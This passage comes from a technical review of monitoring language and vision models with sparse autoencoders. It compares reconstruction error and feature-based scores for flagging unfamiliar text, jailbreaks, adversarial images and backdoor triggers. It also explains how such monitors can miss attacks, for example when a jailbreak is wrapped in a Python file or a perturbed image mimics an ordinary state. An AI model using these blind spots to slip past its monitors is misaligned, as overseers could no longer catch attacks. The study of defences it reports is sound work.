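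A company with a narrow service could train its dictionary on text from its own domain. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) did this with clinical text for Gemma 2 9B. The specialised dictionaries left a smaller error than Gemma Scope's, and the error's size and direction were harder to predict from the activation. The operator therefore gets a lower baseline error, but the remaining variation is harder to correct for.

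### Subtracting the expected error

A high raw error, then, often says more about the kind of token than about whether anything is wrong. A better score would be the error minus the error that the operator expects for an ordinary token of that kind:

$$s = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 - E(x, p, c)$$

Here $E$ is a prediction fitted on reference data. It can use the activation $x$, the position $p$ and the context $c$, such as the language or whether the text is code.

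Here is an invented example with two tokens:

| Token | Raw error | Expected error | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indentation late in a long Python file, nothing wrong | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| Word early in a short prompt, model in an unusual state | 22 | 10 | 12 |

The harmless indentation has a higher raw error than the anomaly, so an alarm with a limit of 30 would flag the indentation and miss the anomaly. The corrected score reverses the order, and a limit of 5 flags only the anomaly. Dividing every error by the same median, as Suresh and colleagues do, would not help here because it doesn't change the ranking of the tokens. If errors on code also vary more than errors on chat, the operator can divide each corrected score by the usual spread for that kind of text.

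The regressions can be used to estimate how much subtracting the predicted error would help detection. If a prediction explains 70% of the variance in squared error, the standard deviation of the remainder is $\sqrt{0.3}$, or 55%, of the original, and this falls to 22% if the prediction explains 95%. An anomaly that adds a fixed amount of error would then be 1.8 to 4.5 times as large relative to the standard deviation, provided that it leaves the prediction unchanged. I calculated this range as a best case for later positions in a text. False alarms depend on rare extreme errors, which the regressions may predict less well than typical ones.

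### Could the correction hide an anomaly?

The condition that an anomaly leaves the prediction unchanged may fail, because the most accurate predictions use the same activation that contains the anomaly. In the toy dictionary, activations on code tokens have a 2 as their third number, and the regression predicts an error of 4 for them. If a jailbreak produces the activation (2,0,2) in the middle of ordinary prose, the raw error and the predicted error are both 4, so the corrected score is 0. The correction removes the whole signal because the jailbreak uses a direction that the reference data contains for harmless reasons.

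If the jailbreak uses the same direction much more strongly, some of the signal remains, because the squared error grows faster than the weighted sum that predicts it. For (2,0,5), the raw error is 25 and the prediction is 10, which leaves 15.

An entirely new direction is different because the reference data doesn't determine its weight in the regression. Suppose every activation has a fourth number that is always 0 in the reference data. Any weight on that number fits the data equally well. With a weight of 0, the anomaly (2,0,0,2) keeps its full error of 4, but with a weight of 2 it scores 0. The operator should therefore penalise large weights when fitting the regression, which pushes a weight towards 0 when it doesn't improve the fit.

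A more cautious correction would predict the error using only the position, the token and the kind of text. None of these depends on the model's internal state, so the correction can't subtract the error that an anomaly in the activation adds. It will probably leave more of the ordinary variation in place, though, because token identity predicted the error poorly in most layers. Predicting a large dictionary's error from a small one's would again risk subtracting the anomaly's effect, since an anomaly could raise both errors.

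Engels and colleagues studied ordinary text and did not test any of these corrections as a detector. An operator could compare them on known anomalies to check whether the activation-based version misses any that the cautious one catches. An attacker could exploit even the cautious version. If it allows for large errors on code, the attacker could wrap a jailbreak in a Python file, where an unusual state is more likely to pass as normal.

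## How are unusual features scored, and do the scores detect unfamiliar text?

An operator can score the features instead of correcting the error. The simplest score counts how many features are active. Other scores give rare features more weight, compare the active features with a normal profile, or measure how features follow one another from layer to layer. Most of these scores don't use the reconstruction error. The exception is the energy score of Suresh and colleagues, which adds a feature term to the error.

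### Counting features

A feature count can describe one token or a whole text. If three tokens activate features 1 and 2, features 2 and 3, and features 1 and 3, the count is 2 on every token, but the text uses 3 different features. Suresh and colleagues used the whole-text count to test the effect of typos on a GPT-2 model with 25 million parameters. They trained the model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, so it had seen almost no typos.

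Text with a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more features at layer 6 than the clean version did. The model's tokens are single characters and the typos never change a word's length, so the extra features can't come from extra tokens.

The count also rose in Llama 3.1 8B, by up to 10.2% on multiple-choice questions with typos in 75% of the words. This result is harder to interpret because Llama's tokenizer often splits a misspelled word into more tokens than a correctly spelled one, and more tokens give more features a chance to fire. The paper reports no correction for this.

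Unfamiliar inputs may not always make a model's internal state less sparse. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that harder questions and longer documents concentrate the model's last activation in fewer of its numbers. They measured the raw numbers in the final layer, where the effect was clearest, rather than dictionary features, so their result can be true even if unfamiliar inputs make dictionary features less sparse. Still, an alarm based on a sparsity limit could flag harmless inputs, such as harder maths problems. The trend is also noisy on single inputs, and an alarm has to work on single inputs.

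A TopK dictionary keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, so the set of active features can change for trivial reasons. For example, if it keeps 64 features and the 64th and 65th have strengths of 0.51 and 0.50, a small change in wording can swap them. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) compares texts with their paraphrases and traces this problem to competing features just below the cut-off.

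### The energy score

A count treats a feature that fires on every tenth token like one that fires once in a million. The energy score of Suresh and colleagues gives the rarer feature more weight:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the dictionary's training data, and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which feature $i$ fires. The weight is 2.2 for a feature that fires on 10% of tokens and 9.2 for one that fires on 0.01%. It is 0 at 50% and negative above that, so features that fire on more than half of tokens lower the score. A feature that never fired in training would have infinite weight, so the operator has to cap it.

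Suppose an ordinary token has the median error and two active features. One has a strength of 2 and fires on 10% of tokens, and the other has a strength of 1 and fires on 2%. The energy is

$$1 + 2 \times 2.20 + 1 \times 3.89 = 9.3$$

Suppose another token has twice the median error and the same two features, plus a rare one with a strength of 1 that fires on 0.01% of tokens. Its energy is 2 + 8.3 + 9.2 = 19.5. The rare feature accounts for 9.2 of the increase, and the doubled error for 1.

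If features switched on and off independently, the negative log probability of a pattern of active features would be a constant plus the weight $\log((1-p_i)/p_i)$ for each active feature. The energy score multiplies each weight by the feature's strength.

Real features are not independent, and the score can't detect an unusual combination of common features. In the toy dictionary from earlier, each of the two features fires on half of the ordinary activations, so both weights are 0. The ordinary state (3,0,0.1), the forbidden combination (3,3,0.1) and the extreme state (30,0,0.1) all have an energy of 1, although the T²-like score easily flagged the last two.

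### Results on typos and writing style

Suresh and colleagues trained L1 dictionaries on all eight layers of their small GPT-2, using the same stories they had used to train the model. They made typos by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one near it on the keyboard, or changing capitals. At layer 6, the mean energy was 527.9 on clean stories and 568.7 on the same stories with typos in half the words.

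Writing style had a similar effect. The mean was 558.0 on modern poetry and 600.4 on Shakespeare, so correctly spelled Shakespeare scored as more unusual than stories with every second word misspelled.

To measure detection, the researchers compared the energy score with Mahalanobis distance and with entropy, a measure of how unsure the model is. The table gives the AUROC for telling clean stories from misspelled ones:

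| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy (error and features combined) | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

Both internal scores separate the texts almost perfectly at 80%, so the comparison at 20% is more informative. The energy score is better there by about 0.05. Its correlation with Mahalanobis distance on this test was −0.07, so the two scores rank the samples very differently. A detector that used both might do better than either alone, but the paper doesn't test one.

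The score also seems to be related to how much the model has left to learn. The researchers divided misspelled stories into ten groups by energy and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each group. When 80% of the words had typos, the copy trained on the highest-energy group ended with a 2.9% lower loss than the copy trained on the lowest-energy group. The difference was 1.6% when they grouped the stories by Mahalanobis distance and 0.1% when they grouped them by entropy.

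Retraining the dictionary from three other random starting points gave nearly identical energy distributions, even though such dictionaries learn different individual features. An operator can therefore replace a dictionary without expecting the detector to change much.

The evidence that the choice of layer hardly matters is weaker. The researchers classified each sample as clean or misspelled at every layer and measured how often the layers agreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between 0.866 and 0.984. But they used stories with typos in 80% of the words, which the score separates almost perfectly from clean ones. If two layers each classify 97% of a balanced set correctly, they can disagree on at most 6% of it, so kappa will be about 0.88 or higher. The layers might agree much less on subtle anomalies.

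On Llama 3.1 8B, with a ready-made dictionary at layer 19, the mean energy rose 11%, from 771.8 on clean stories to 858.9 on stories with typos in 80% of the words, but the distributions overlapped more than for GPT-2. Suresh and colleagues suggest that Llama's training data contained many typos. They give no AUROC for Llama on typos, so their best detection results come from a model about 300 times smaller, trained only on simple stories.

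### Is the signal in the error or in the features?

The paper does not report how well reconstruction error alone detects anything. It gives results for the number of features alone, and it states that Shakespeare and poetry raise the reconstruction error but gives no numbers for this. All the energy results above are therefore for a combined score.

The reported means suggest that one term makes up nearly all of the score, though it is not certain which. If the formula is read literally, the error term is typically 1, so almost all of the mean score of 527.9 on clean stories would come from the features. The error could explain the rise to 568.7 on misspelled text only if it averaged roughly 40 times the median error.

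Another possible reading is that the researchers divided a sum by a median of means, since the formula adds up the squared differences over all 512 numbers in an activation, while the text calls the error a mean. The typical error term would then be about 512, and the features would contribute very little. This fits GPT-2 surprisingly well. It fits Llama badly, because Llama's activations have 4,096 numbers, which would make the typical error term about 4,096, but its mean energy on clean stories was only 771.8. The dictionary would have to rebuild simple stories with less than a fifth of its typical error on the chats it was trained on.

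The literal reading is therefore more likely, and if it is correct, the typo results provide almost no evidence about reconstruction error. Separate AUROCs for the two terms would settle the matter, and anyone with the model and the dictionary could compute them in an afternoon.

A second useful control would be a dictionary with some parts frozen at random values. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that such dictionaries match fully trained ones on the standard evaluation metrics. If such a dictionary detected typos as accurately as a fully trained one, the learned features would not be the reason that the energy score works.

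### Comparing features with a normal profile

Research on images has gone further in using combinations of features. An image classifier assigns every picture to a class, so researchers can record which features are normally active for each class and how strongly. *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) does this with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches and collects the result in a single vector.

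They trained a TopK dictionary on these vectors, with 7,680 features of which 128 can be active at once. For each of 1,000 classes they averaged the feature strengths over the training images. To score a new image, the detector looks up the profile of the predicted class and keeps only the 15% of features with the highest averages. It then rescales both the profile and the image's own strengths so that each adds up to 1, and computes the divergence between them:

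$$\text{score} = \sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

$P_i$ is the image's share for feature $i$, and $Q_i$ is the share in the profile. The score does not use the reconstruction error. Suppose a class has three core features with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. An image with shares of 40%, 30% and 30% scores 0.17. An image with the same shares as the profile scores 0, even if its features are all half as strong as usual.

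Oh and colleagues found that unfamiliar images mostly activate the core features of whichever class the model assigns them to, but more weakly and more evenly than familiar images do. The energy score rises with feature strength. If unfamiliar text behaved the same way, its weaker core features would lower its energy, and other features would have to offset that drop for the score to detect it.

The method detected 59% of unfamiliar images on average over five test sets, with the limit set so that 5% of ordinary images raised a false alarm. The rate ranged from 18% on the hardest set to 82% on the easiest. The best version of Mahalanobis distance in the main comparison detected 57%, but its AUROC was slightly higher, at 0.876 compared with 0.873 for the method.

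The dictionary loses this small lead to Mahalanobis++, a newer version of the Mahalanobis method that rescales the activations before measuring the distance. The supplement to *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) lists its averages over the same five sets as a 60.5% detection rate and an AUROC of 0.887, both better than the dictionary's. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images, the dictionary also did worse than ViM, which combines a leftover part of the activation, similar to Q, with the classifier's outputs.

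In a second vision study, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result. They trained dictionaries on several layers and measured the cosine similarity between an image's features and the average for its class. Their mean AUROC on unfamiliar kinds of image was 0.924, against 0.894 for the best alternative. With ResNet-50, an older type of network, the scores were closer, at 0.896 and 0.893. Cosine similarity was the best measure they tried, but Oh and colleagues found it the worst of three, so the best measure probably depends on the layers and the dictionary.

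An operator can't apply either method directly to a chatbot, because its prompts don't come with a list of classes. The operator could instead use a separate profile for each language or task, but would then have to decide how finely to divide the traffic, and a prompt that belongs to no group would look anomalous even if it was harmless.

### Following features through the layers

A prompt might activate familiar features at every layer but connect them in an unfamiliar way. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) built a detector for such cases in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*. They wanted to help a company restrict a chatbot to its intended subject, using only examples of that subject as reference data.

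They used Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters and a ready-made dictionary of about 16,000 features for each layer. At every layer the detector averages each feature's strength over the tokens of the text, removes features that are common in text generally, and keeps the ten strongest. It ignores their exact strengths from then on. From the reference texts it learns how often feature $i$ at one layer appears together with feature $j$ at the next:

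$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{C(i,j) + \alpha}{N(i) + \alpha D}$$

$C(i,j)$ is the number of reference texts containing the pair, $N(i)$ is the sum of these counts over all pairs that start with $i$, and $D$ is the number of features in the dictionary. The small constant $\alpha$ keeps unseen pairs from having a probability of 0. A new text has 100 pairs between any two neighbouring layers, and its score is the average of $-\log p(j \mid i)$ over all these pairs.

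For example, suppose that feature $i$ appeared in 200 reference texts, so that $N(i)$ is 2,000, and that feature $j$ followed it in 100 of them. With $\alpha = 1$ and $D = 16{,}384$, this pair contributes 5.2 to the average. If $j$ had never followed $i$, the pair would contribute 9.8. Oddly, if $i$ itself had never appeared in the reference texts, the pair would contribute only 9.7, so a pair that starts with a completely new feature counts as slightly less surprising than a new pair that starts with a familiar one.

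In a simpler version of the method, Shaheen and Mendelson checked only whether features or pairs had occurred in the reference texts at all. The mean AUROC was 0.84 for single features and 0.92 for pairs, so the links between layers contain extra information. Chains of three features did no better than pairs.

They compared the full method with a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a text becomes after the model is fine-tuned on the reference data. The AUROC results were:

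| Reference and unfamiliar texts | Transitions, 2B | Likelihood ratio, 2B | Transitions, 9B | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts and sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Newsgroup posts and film reviews (IMDB) | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| One news topic and three others (AG News, mean of four) | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Requests to a voice assistant (SNIPS) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
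| Requests outside 150 supported kinds (CLINC150) | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The transition method is clearly the best only on news topics. Using the larger model improves results on some tests and worsens them on others. Of the texts Shaheen and Mendelson compared with newsgroup posts, film reviews were the hardest to distinguish from them. With the smaller model, catching 95% of the film reviews meant also flagging 62% of the newsgroup posts. The film reviews were also the longest texts, so some of the success on the other sets may come from detecting short texts.

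Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the poor result on CLINC150 to features that are too coarse. Many requests that differ only slightly activate the same features, which therefore barely distinguish supported requests from unsupported ones. Some of the mistakes on news are ones a human editor might also have made. For example, a detector trained on business news accepted technology stories about Intel's profits and Gateway's quarterly loss.

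They also tried the method without a dictionary, using transitions between the strongest raw numbers in each activation. With the same type of sequence model, the AUROC on the news topics fell from 0.91 to 0.75. The dictionary clearly helps this method, but single numbers in an activation are a weak alternative to compare it with.

### Are typos a good substitute for threats?

Researchers use typos because they can add them in exact amounts and compare each text with its clean version. In tests by Suresh and colleagues, typos in 5% of the words reduced Llama's accuracy on the MMLU benchmark from 66.7% to 51.0%. An alarm that reacted to typos could warn users that an answer may be unreliable.

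Typos are an imperfect substitute for an attack, though. They are spread over the whole text, whereas a backdoor trigger may be a single word. They also change only the spelling, and a jailbreak or a deceptive plan can be written in perfect English. The typo and Shakespeare results are most relevant to the jailbreaks that do rely on strange spelling or an archaic style.

Different anomalies may also appear at different layers. Karmacharya and colleagues found that image corruption such as blur was easiest to detect in earlier layers, while some unfamiliar kinds of object were easiest to detect at the last layer they tested. Typos are more like blur, so an operator who used them to choose a layer might pick one that works badly for a well-written jailbreak.

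The larger problem is that public chatbots routinely receive typos, poems and homework on *Hamlet*, so a detector that flags them raises false alarms. The operator would respond by adding such texts to the reference data. A rare feature that fires on misspellings would then become common, its weight would fall, and much of the measured advantage on typos could disappear.

A more relevant experiment would include misspelled, poetic and out-of-scope prompts among the ordinary inputs and test whether dangerous prompts still score higher. The dangerous and harmless prompts would need to match in length, topic and style.

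## Can it flag jailbreaks?

Studies of jailbreak detection mix two tasks. One is to detect that the model is in an unfamiliar state, using only ordinary data. The other is to recognise harmful intent, using prompts labelled as harmful or harmless. Reconstruction error needs no labels, but most of the good results so far come from detectors trained partly on labelled examples.

### Successful and failed jailbreaks

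Suresh and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 9,938 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks. Another model graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 3 or more as a success, which gave 4,571 successes and 5,367 failures. They then looked at the layer 19 activation on the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything.

Of the 100 features that correlated most with jailbreak success, a successful jailbreak activated 10.2 on average and a failed one 5.3. Successful jailbreaks also activated more features overall. A one-class classifier, which learns the normal range of one group and rejects anything outside it, distinguished the two groups with 67.8% accuracy from the count of extra features alone, compared with 54% for always guessing "failed".

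All of these figures describe features. The paper reports neither the reconstruction error nor the energy score for jailbreaks.

The researchers chose the 100 features because they correlate with jailbreak success, so an operator would need examples of successful jailbreaks, not just ordinary data, to pick them. Choosing and counting features on the same prompts would also create some gap by chance. By a rough calculation, the best 100 of 65,536 unrelated features would give a gap of less than 2 on this many prompts, so most of the observed gap of 4.9 is probably real.

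The classifier flagged about 67% of the successful jailbreaks and 32% of the failed ones. The larger problem is that both groups are attacks, so neither number is a false alarm rate on ordinary prompts.

The false alarm rate could be high. By the last token of a prompt, the model may already be leaning towards complying or refusing, so some of the 100 features may only indicate that it will comply. Because the model complies with nearly every harmless request, an alarm built on such features would flag ordinary traffic more often than failed attacks.

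A follow-up experiment fits this reading. The researchers fine-tuned the model to move the features of successful jailbreaks towards the average for failed ones, so that its internal state looked more like a refusal. On 1,988 held-out prompts, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46% to 7%. The model still answered most harmless prompts that sound harmful, refusing 3.0% of them compared with 3.5% before. Checking for the same 100 features in a few thousand harmless chats would show how many of them reflect compliance in general.

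### Perturbed images

The most direct test of the error's size is in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which studies a model that reads images as well as text. The paper introduces SAEgis, a detector for images whose pixels an attacker has altered so that the model describes something that isn't there. These attacks are not text jailbreaks, but they pose the same problem of spotting a manipulated internal state.

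The researchers trained TopK dictionaries at nine places in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, each with 32,768 features, of which 64 can be active at a time. They tried reconstruction error as an anomaly score and found "negligible differences" in it between clean and attacked images. They give no numbers for this result and left reconstruction error out of their main comparison.

The design of the attacks is a likely reason for this. Two of the study's three attacks adjust an image until the features a vision model extracts from it resemble those of a chosen target image. If this works, the attacked image puts the model in roughly the state that an ordinary picture of something else would produce, and the dictionary has learned to reconstruct states like that.

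Features worked much better, but SAEgis needs examples of attacks to choose them. It compares 800 clean images with 100 attacked ones and keeps the 256 features that respond most strongly to the attacks. Its score is the average number of these features active per image token. It sets the detection threshold using 100 other clean images, aiming for a false alarm rate of 2%. Combining scores from three layers, SAEgis caught 97% of attacks on average when the test images and attacks were of the same kind as the examples.

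The limit did not always carry over to other kinds of images. With features and a limit chosen on medical images, SAEgis caught every natural image altered by one of the newer attacks but also flagged about 22 of the 100 clean natural images. A single-layer version, moved from natural images to medical ones, flagged about 41 of the 100 clean images. These false-alarm counts are calculated from the reported precision, the share of alarms that are real, given that each test used 100 clean and 100 attacked images.

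A simpler detector without a dictionary raised more false alarms. It compares an activation with the average clean activation and the average attacked one. In one test that moved from medical to natural images, it flagged about 95 of 100 clean images, while SAEgis flagged 10. Both caught nearly all the attacks, so the simpler detector may only have needed a new threshold. The paper doesn't report an AUROC for either detector, which would show whether the dictionary separates clean and attacked images better.

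New attacks caused a different failure. With features chosen on an older attack, the single-layer version caught a newer attack only 35% of the time on one set of natural images. The same method caught 91% at an early vision layer and 99% with all three layers together. The simpler detector also improved with three layers, catching 100%. An operator who can't predict the attack has good reason to monitor several layers, with or without a dictionary.

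### An autoencoder on safety scores

Reconstruction error can detect jailbreaks well if the autoencoder reconstructs something more relevant than a raw activation. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) first train a linear probe at every layer, using 100 pairs of harmless and openly harmful inputs, to give the probability that an input is harmful. They keep the layers where the probe is at least 90% accurate, which leaves a short list of safety scores for each input.

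A small dense autoencoder then learns to reconstruct the scores of 320 harmless inputs, and its squared error is the anomaly score. The method uses labels for harmful intent but no jailbreak examples before the test.

In an invented example with three layers, harmless inputs score about (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). A jailbreak scores (0.2, 0.7, 0.3) because it hides the harm better in the last layer than in the middle one. If the autoencoder returns the usual (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) for the jailbreak, the squared error is 0.41. Liang and colleagues found that attacks leave traces of this kind in the intermediate layers.

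Tests of the method covered six jailbreak attacks and three models. One attack, MML, hides a harmful request in mirrored text inside an image and gives the model a scrambled list of the words.

| Model | AUROC, mean of six attacks | Detection at 1% false alarms, mean of six | AUROC, MML | Detection at 1% false alarms, MML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.98 | 49% | 0.96 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.98 | 76% | 0.93 | 0% |
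| CogVLM | 0.97 | 72% | 0.88 | 0% |

A detector can have an AUROC of 0.96 and a detection rate of 0% when few false alarms are allowed. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, lists the range of the errors. On LLaVA, every MML attack had an error between 0.44 and 0.54. Harmless inputs averaged 0.11, but a few went as high as 0.75. If slightly more than 1% of harmless inputs score above 0.54, a threshold that allows 1% false alarms will miss every MML attack. A threshold that allows about 10% catches nearly all of them. One harmless input that scored higher than an MML attack was a request for Python code to reproduce a figure.

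The choice of harmless test data also changed the results. In the earlier version, the main harmless set was SEED-Bench, a set of questions about images. The mean AUROC was 0.9999 on all three models, and the detection rate at 1% false alarms was at least 99.9%. With MM-Vet2, a more demanding set, the AUROC was between 0.968 and 0.982. LLaVA's average error was 0.0095 on SEED-Bench and 0.107 on MM-Vet2, about 11 times as high. LLaVA's limit was 0.075, based on a third harmless set, so the average MM-Vet2 error was already above it.

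Unfamiliar subjects alone did not raise the error much. Liang and colleagues scored harmless exam questions on art, computer science and mathematics, and LLaVA's average errors were between 0.03 and 0.11, compared with 0.48 to 0.90 for the six attacks. This is an advantage over detectors that respond to typos or Shakespeare, and it probably comes from the probes, which discard most information about subject and style.

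When Liang and colleagues replaced the safety scores with raw activations from all layers, the AUROC fell to between 0.151 and 0.483. An AUROC below 0.5 means that attacks usually had smaller errors than harmless inputs. Reversing the score would turn 0.151 into 0.849, but an operator without attack examples wouldn't know to reverse it.

The experiment was a difficult test for raw activations because the autoencoder had only 320 inputs to learn from, and a model with 32 layers of 4,096 numbers produces about 131,000 numbers per input. A dictionary trained on millions of activations might do better. Still, this is one of the few results that measure reconstruction error on raw activations during jailbreaks, and the error was lower on jailbreaks than on ordinary prompts, the opposite of what a detector based on high error requires.

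It is less clear how much the autoencoder adds to the probes. In the revised paper, a method without it that flagged an input when any layer's score passed that layer's limit had an AUROC of about 0.86 to 0.88. That is a fairly weak alternative, since a single noisy layer can trigger it. The plain average of the layer scores would be a better comparison.

### Recognising harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether dictionaries help detect harmful requests in Gemma 2 9B when labels are available, even if a jailbreak disguises the requests. Their training data combined harmful requests and ordinary instructions with four jailbreaks. They added harmless tasks that contain harmful text, such as counting the words in a dangerous request. The final test used different datasets, two new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks.

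A linear probe on the raw activations reached an AUROC of 0.999 on this test. Probes on the dictionary's features did worse. No single feature could fit even the training data, and a probe on about 20 features fit it but generalized less well to the new jailbreaks. The researchers had expected feature probes to do better, because a probe with only a few features is less able to learn accidental patterns.

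They then trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activation, which keeps everything the dictionary captured and drops the error vector. The table gives the AUROC it lost compared with a probe on the original activation:

| Dictionary | Training data | Similar test data | New data and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

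The loss of 0.048 lowers the AUROC from 0.999 to about 0.951. With the original activation, the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 1 pair in 1,000, compared with about 1 pair in 20 with the rebuilt activation. The loss occurs mostly on new data, which a deployed monitor has to handle.

The researchers suspected that their dictionaries had been trained on too little conversation. The Gemma Scope dictionaries for the chat model were trained on its activations for general web text formatted as user messages, without the model's own replies. Training new dictionaries on chat and fine-tuning the existing ones helped about equally. Resetting some features before fine-tuning, or adding the probe's own training prompts, made no clear difference. Fine-tuning closed about half the gap between feature probes and the linear probe.

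Dictionaries did help with checking the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and it separated them because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers corrected this before training their final probes, so the dictionary contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score. However, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also reports that probes on features don't consistently beat simpler baselines in difficult conditions.

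### What does the dictionary lose?

A larger gap appears in a benchmark called SAEGuardBench. Rahman (2026), in *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, compared eight detection methods on six datasets and four models. Probes on dictionary features did worse than probes on raw activations every time:

| Model | AUROC, raw activations | AUROC, dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
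| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

Rahman blames the way dictionaries are trained. Training rewards a dictionary for explaining variance, so adding a feature for a direction that varies little barely helps, even if that direction perfectly separates safe prompts from unsafe ones. Leaving out a direction with 0.01% of the variance raises the fraction of variance unexplained by only 0.0001. As evidence, Rahman examined the directions most related to safety. The second most important accounts for 13% of the variance in the reconstruction but 58% in the residual (presumably the error vector).

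This plausible explanation probably doesn't account for the whole gap. On Llama 3.1 8B, the features scored slightly below chance, although Suresh and colleagues found features on the same model related to jailbreak success. Missing information should weaken a probe without pushing it below chance, so the classifier may have learned patterns that failed on other data.

Rahman also gave a probe the raw activations and the features together, and it reached between 88% and 106% of the performance of a probe on raw activations alone. Adding features can't remove information, so the drop to 88% must have come from the extra inputs making the probe harder to train. The same difficulty would affect a probe on features alone. Smith and colleagues avoided much of this problem by testing the rebuilt activation, which has as many numbers as the original. Their loss of 0.048 is therefore a better guide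 to how much information the dictionary drops, at least for Gemma 2 9B.

Rahman proposes InterpGuard, a two-stage system in which a linear probe on raw activations first flags prompts. The probe had an AUROC of 0.957 on jailbreak datasets it was not trained on. The system then lists the strongest dictionary features on each flagged prompt, so that a person can see what the prompt seems to be about. *When Benchmarks Lie* describes a similar system that uses a probe on Llama 3.1 8B for detection and dictionary features for interpretation.

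For 98% of harmful prompts, the ten strongest features included at least one related to safety. This result would be more informative if compared with the same percentage for harmless prompts that the probe flagged by mistake. The features may also be misleading about why the probe flagged a prompt. If the probe relies on a direction that the dictionary doesn't capture, the dictionary's features can't explain that part of the probe's output.

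### The direction of the error

If the dictionary drops safety information, that information should be in the error vector. A linear probe makes this easy to check, because its score splits exactly into two parts. With probe weights $w$ and error vector $e = x - \hat{x}$:

$$w^{\top}x = w^{\top}\hat{x} + w^{\top}e$$

The size of the error may contain none of this information. The toy dictionary has no feature for the third number. Suppose that number is 0.1 for harmful prompts and −0.1 for harmless ones. The reconstruction error is then 0.01 for both, but the error vectors point in opposite directions, so their direction separates the prompts perfectly.

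A more realistic example has 4,096 directions. Suppose the squared error averages 100 on ordinary prompts, with a standard deviation of 10. Along one quiet direction, the error vector has a standard deviation of only 0.1, and harmful intent shifts it by 0.5. The table compares four ways to look for the shift, assuming that the errors follow normal distributions and that different directions vary independently:

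| What the monitor measures | Shift, in standard deviations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the error | 0.025 | 0.51 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance, all 4,096 directions | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance, 30 directions including the right one | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| The right direction alone | 5 | above 0.999 |

Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to directions that normally vary little, but across all 4,096 directions, ordinary variation still hides the signal. The operator has to know roughly which directions to check, and usually needs labelled examples to find them. This may also be why SAEgis found a signal in selected features but almost none in the size of the error.

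Smith and colleagues trained probes on the original activation, the features and the rebuilt activation, but not on the error vector, so their results don't show how much of the lost signal it contains. They suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of features, or that the dictionary may represent misleading patterns just as well as the real one. In either case, a probe on the rebuilt activation could fail on new jailbreaks even if the rebuilt activation was missing little.

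A probe on the error vector would also need a control. Gemma Scope reconstructions are slightly smaller in norm than the original activations, so the error vector contains a faint copy of the activation, and a probe could do well by using that copy. To rule this out, a researcher could predict the error vector from the rebuilt activation with a linear regression, subtract the prediction and train the probe on what remains. The test should include new jailbreaks, because a probe on the rebuilt activation already works almost perfectly on familiar ones.

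If the remaining error carries a signal, an operator could combine labels with anomaly detection, much as Liang and colleagues did. The operator would use openly harmful prompts, which are easy to collect, to find a few dozen relevant directions in the error vector, and then use ordinary traffic to set the normal range along those directions. The monitor would flag departures from that range without needing an example of the jailbreak.

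## Can it flag backdoor triggers?

Reconstruction error seems better suited to detecting backdoors than jailbreaks. A jailbreak relies on how the model already processes text, whereas a backdoor adds a mechanism to the weights that stays inactive until the trigger appears. If the reference data contains no triggers, the dictionary has not been fitted to triggered states and may reconstruct them poorly.

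No published study seems to have compared a dictionary's reconstruction error on triggered and ordinary prompts in a backdoored language model. The available evidence is indirect and concerns dictionary features, other activation-based detectors, and one dense autoencoder.

### What the dictionary has seen

A downloaded dictionary often never learned a feature for the backdoor, because its makers trained it on a public model before someone else fine-tuned the backdoor in. But fine-tuning also shifts ordinary activations, which can raise the error on harmless prompts, so the operator has to measure the normal range of errors on the fine-tuned model.

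An operator can avoid this problem by training a new dictionary on the backdoored model, provided the training text contains no triggers. If it contains enough of them, the dictionary learns a feature for the trigger, and the alarm has to be based on the features instead of the error, as with (2,0,2) in the toy dictionary.

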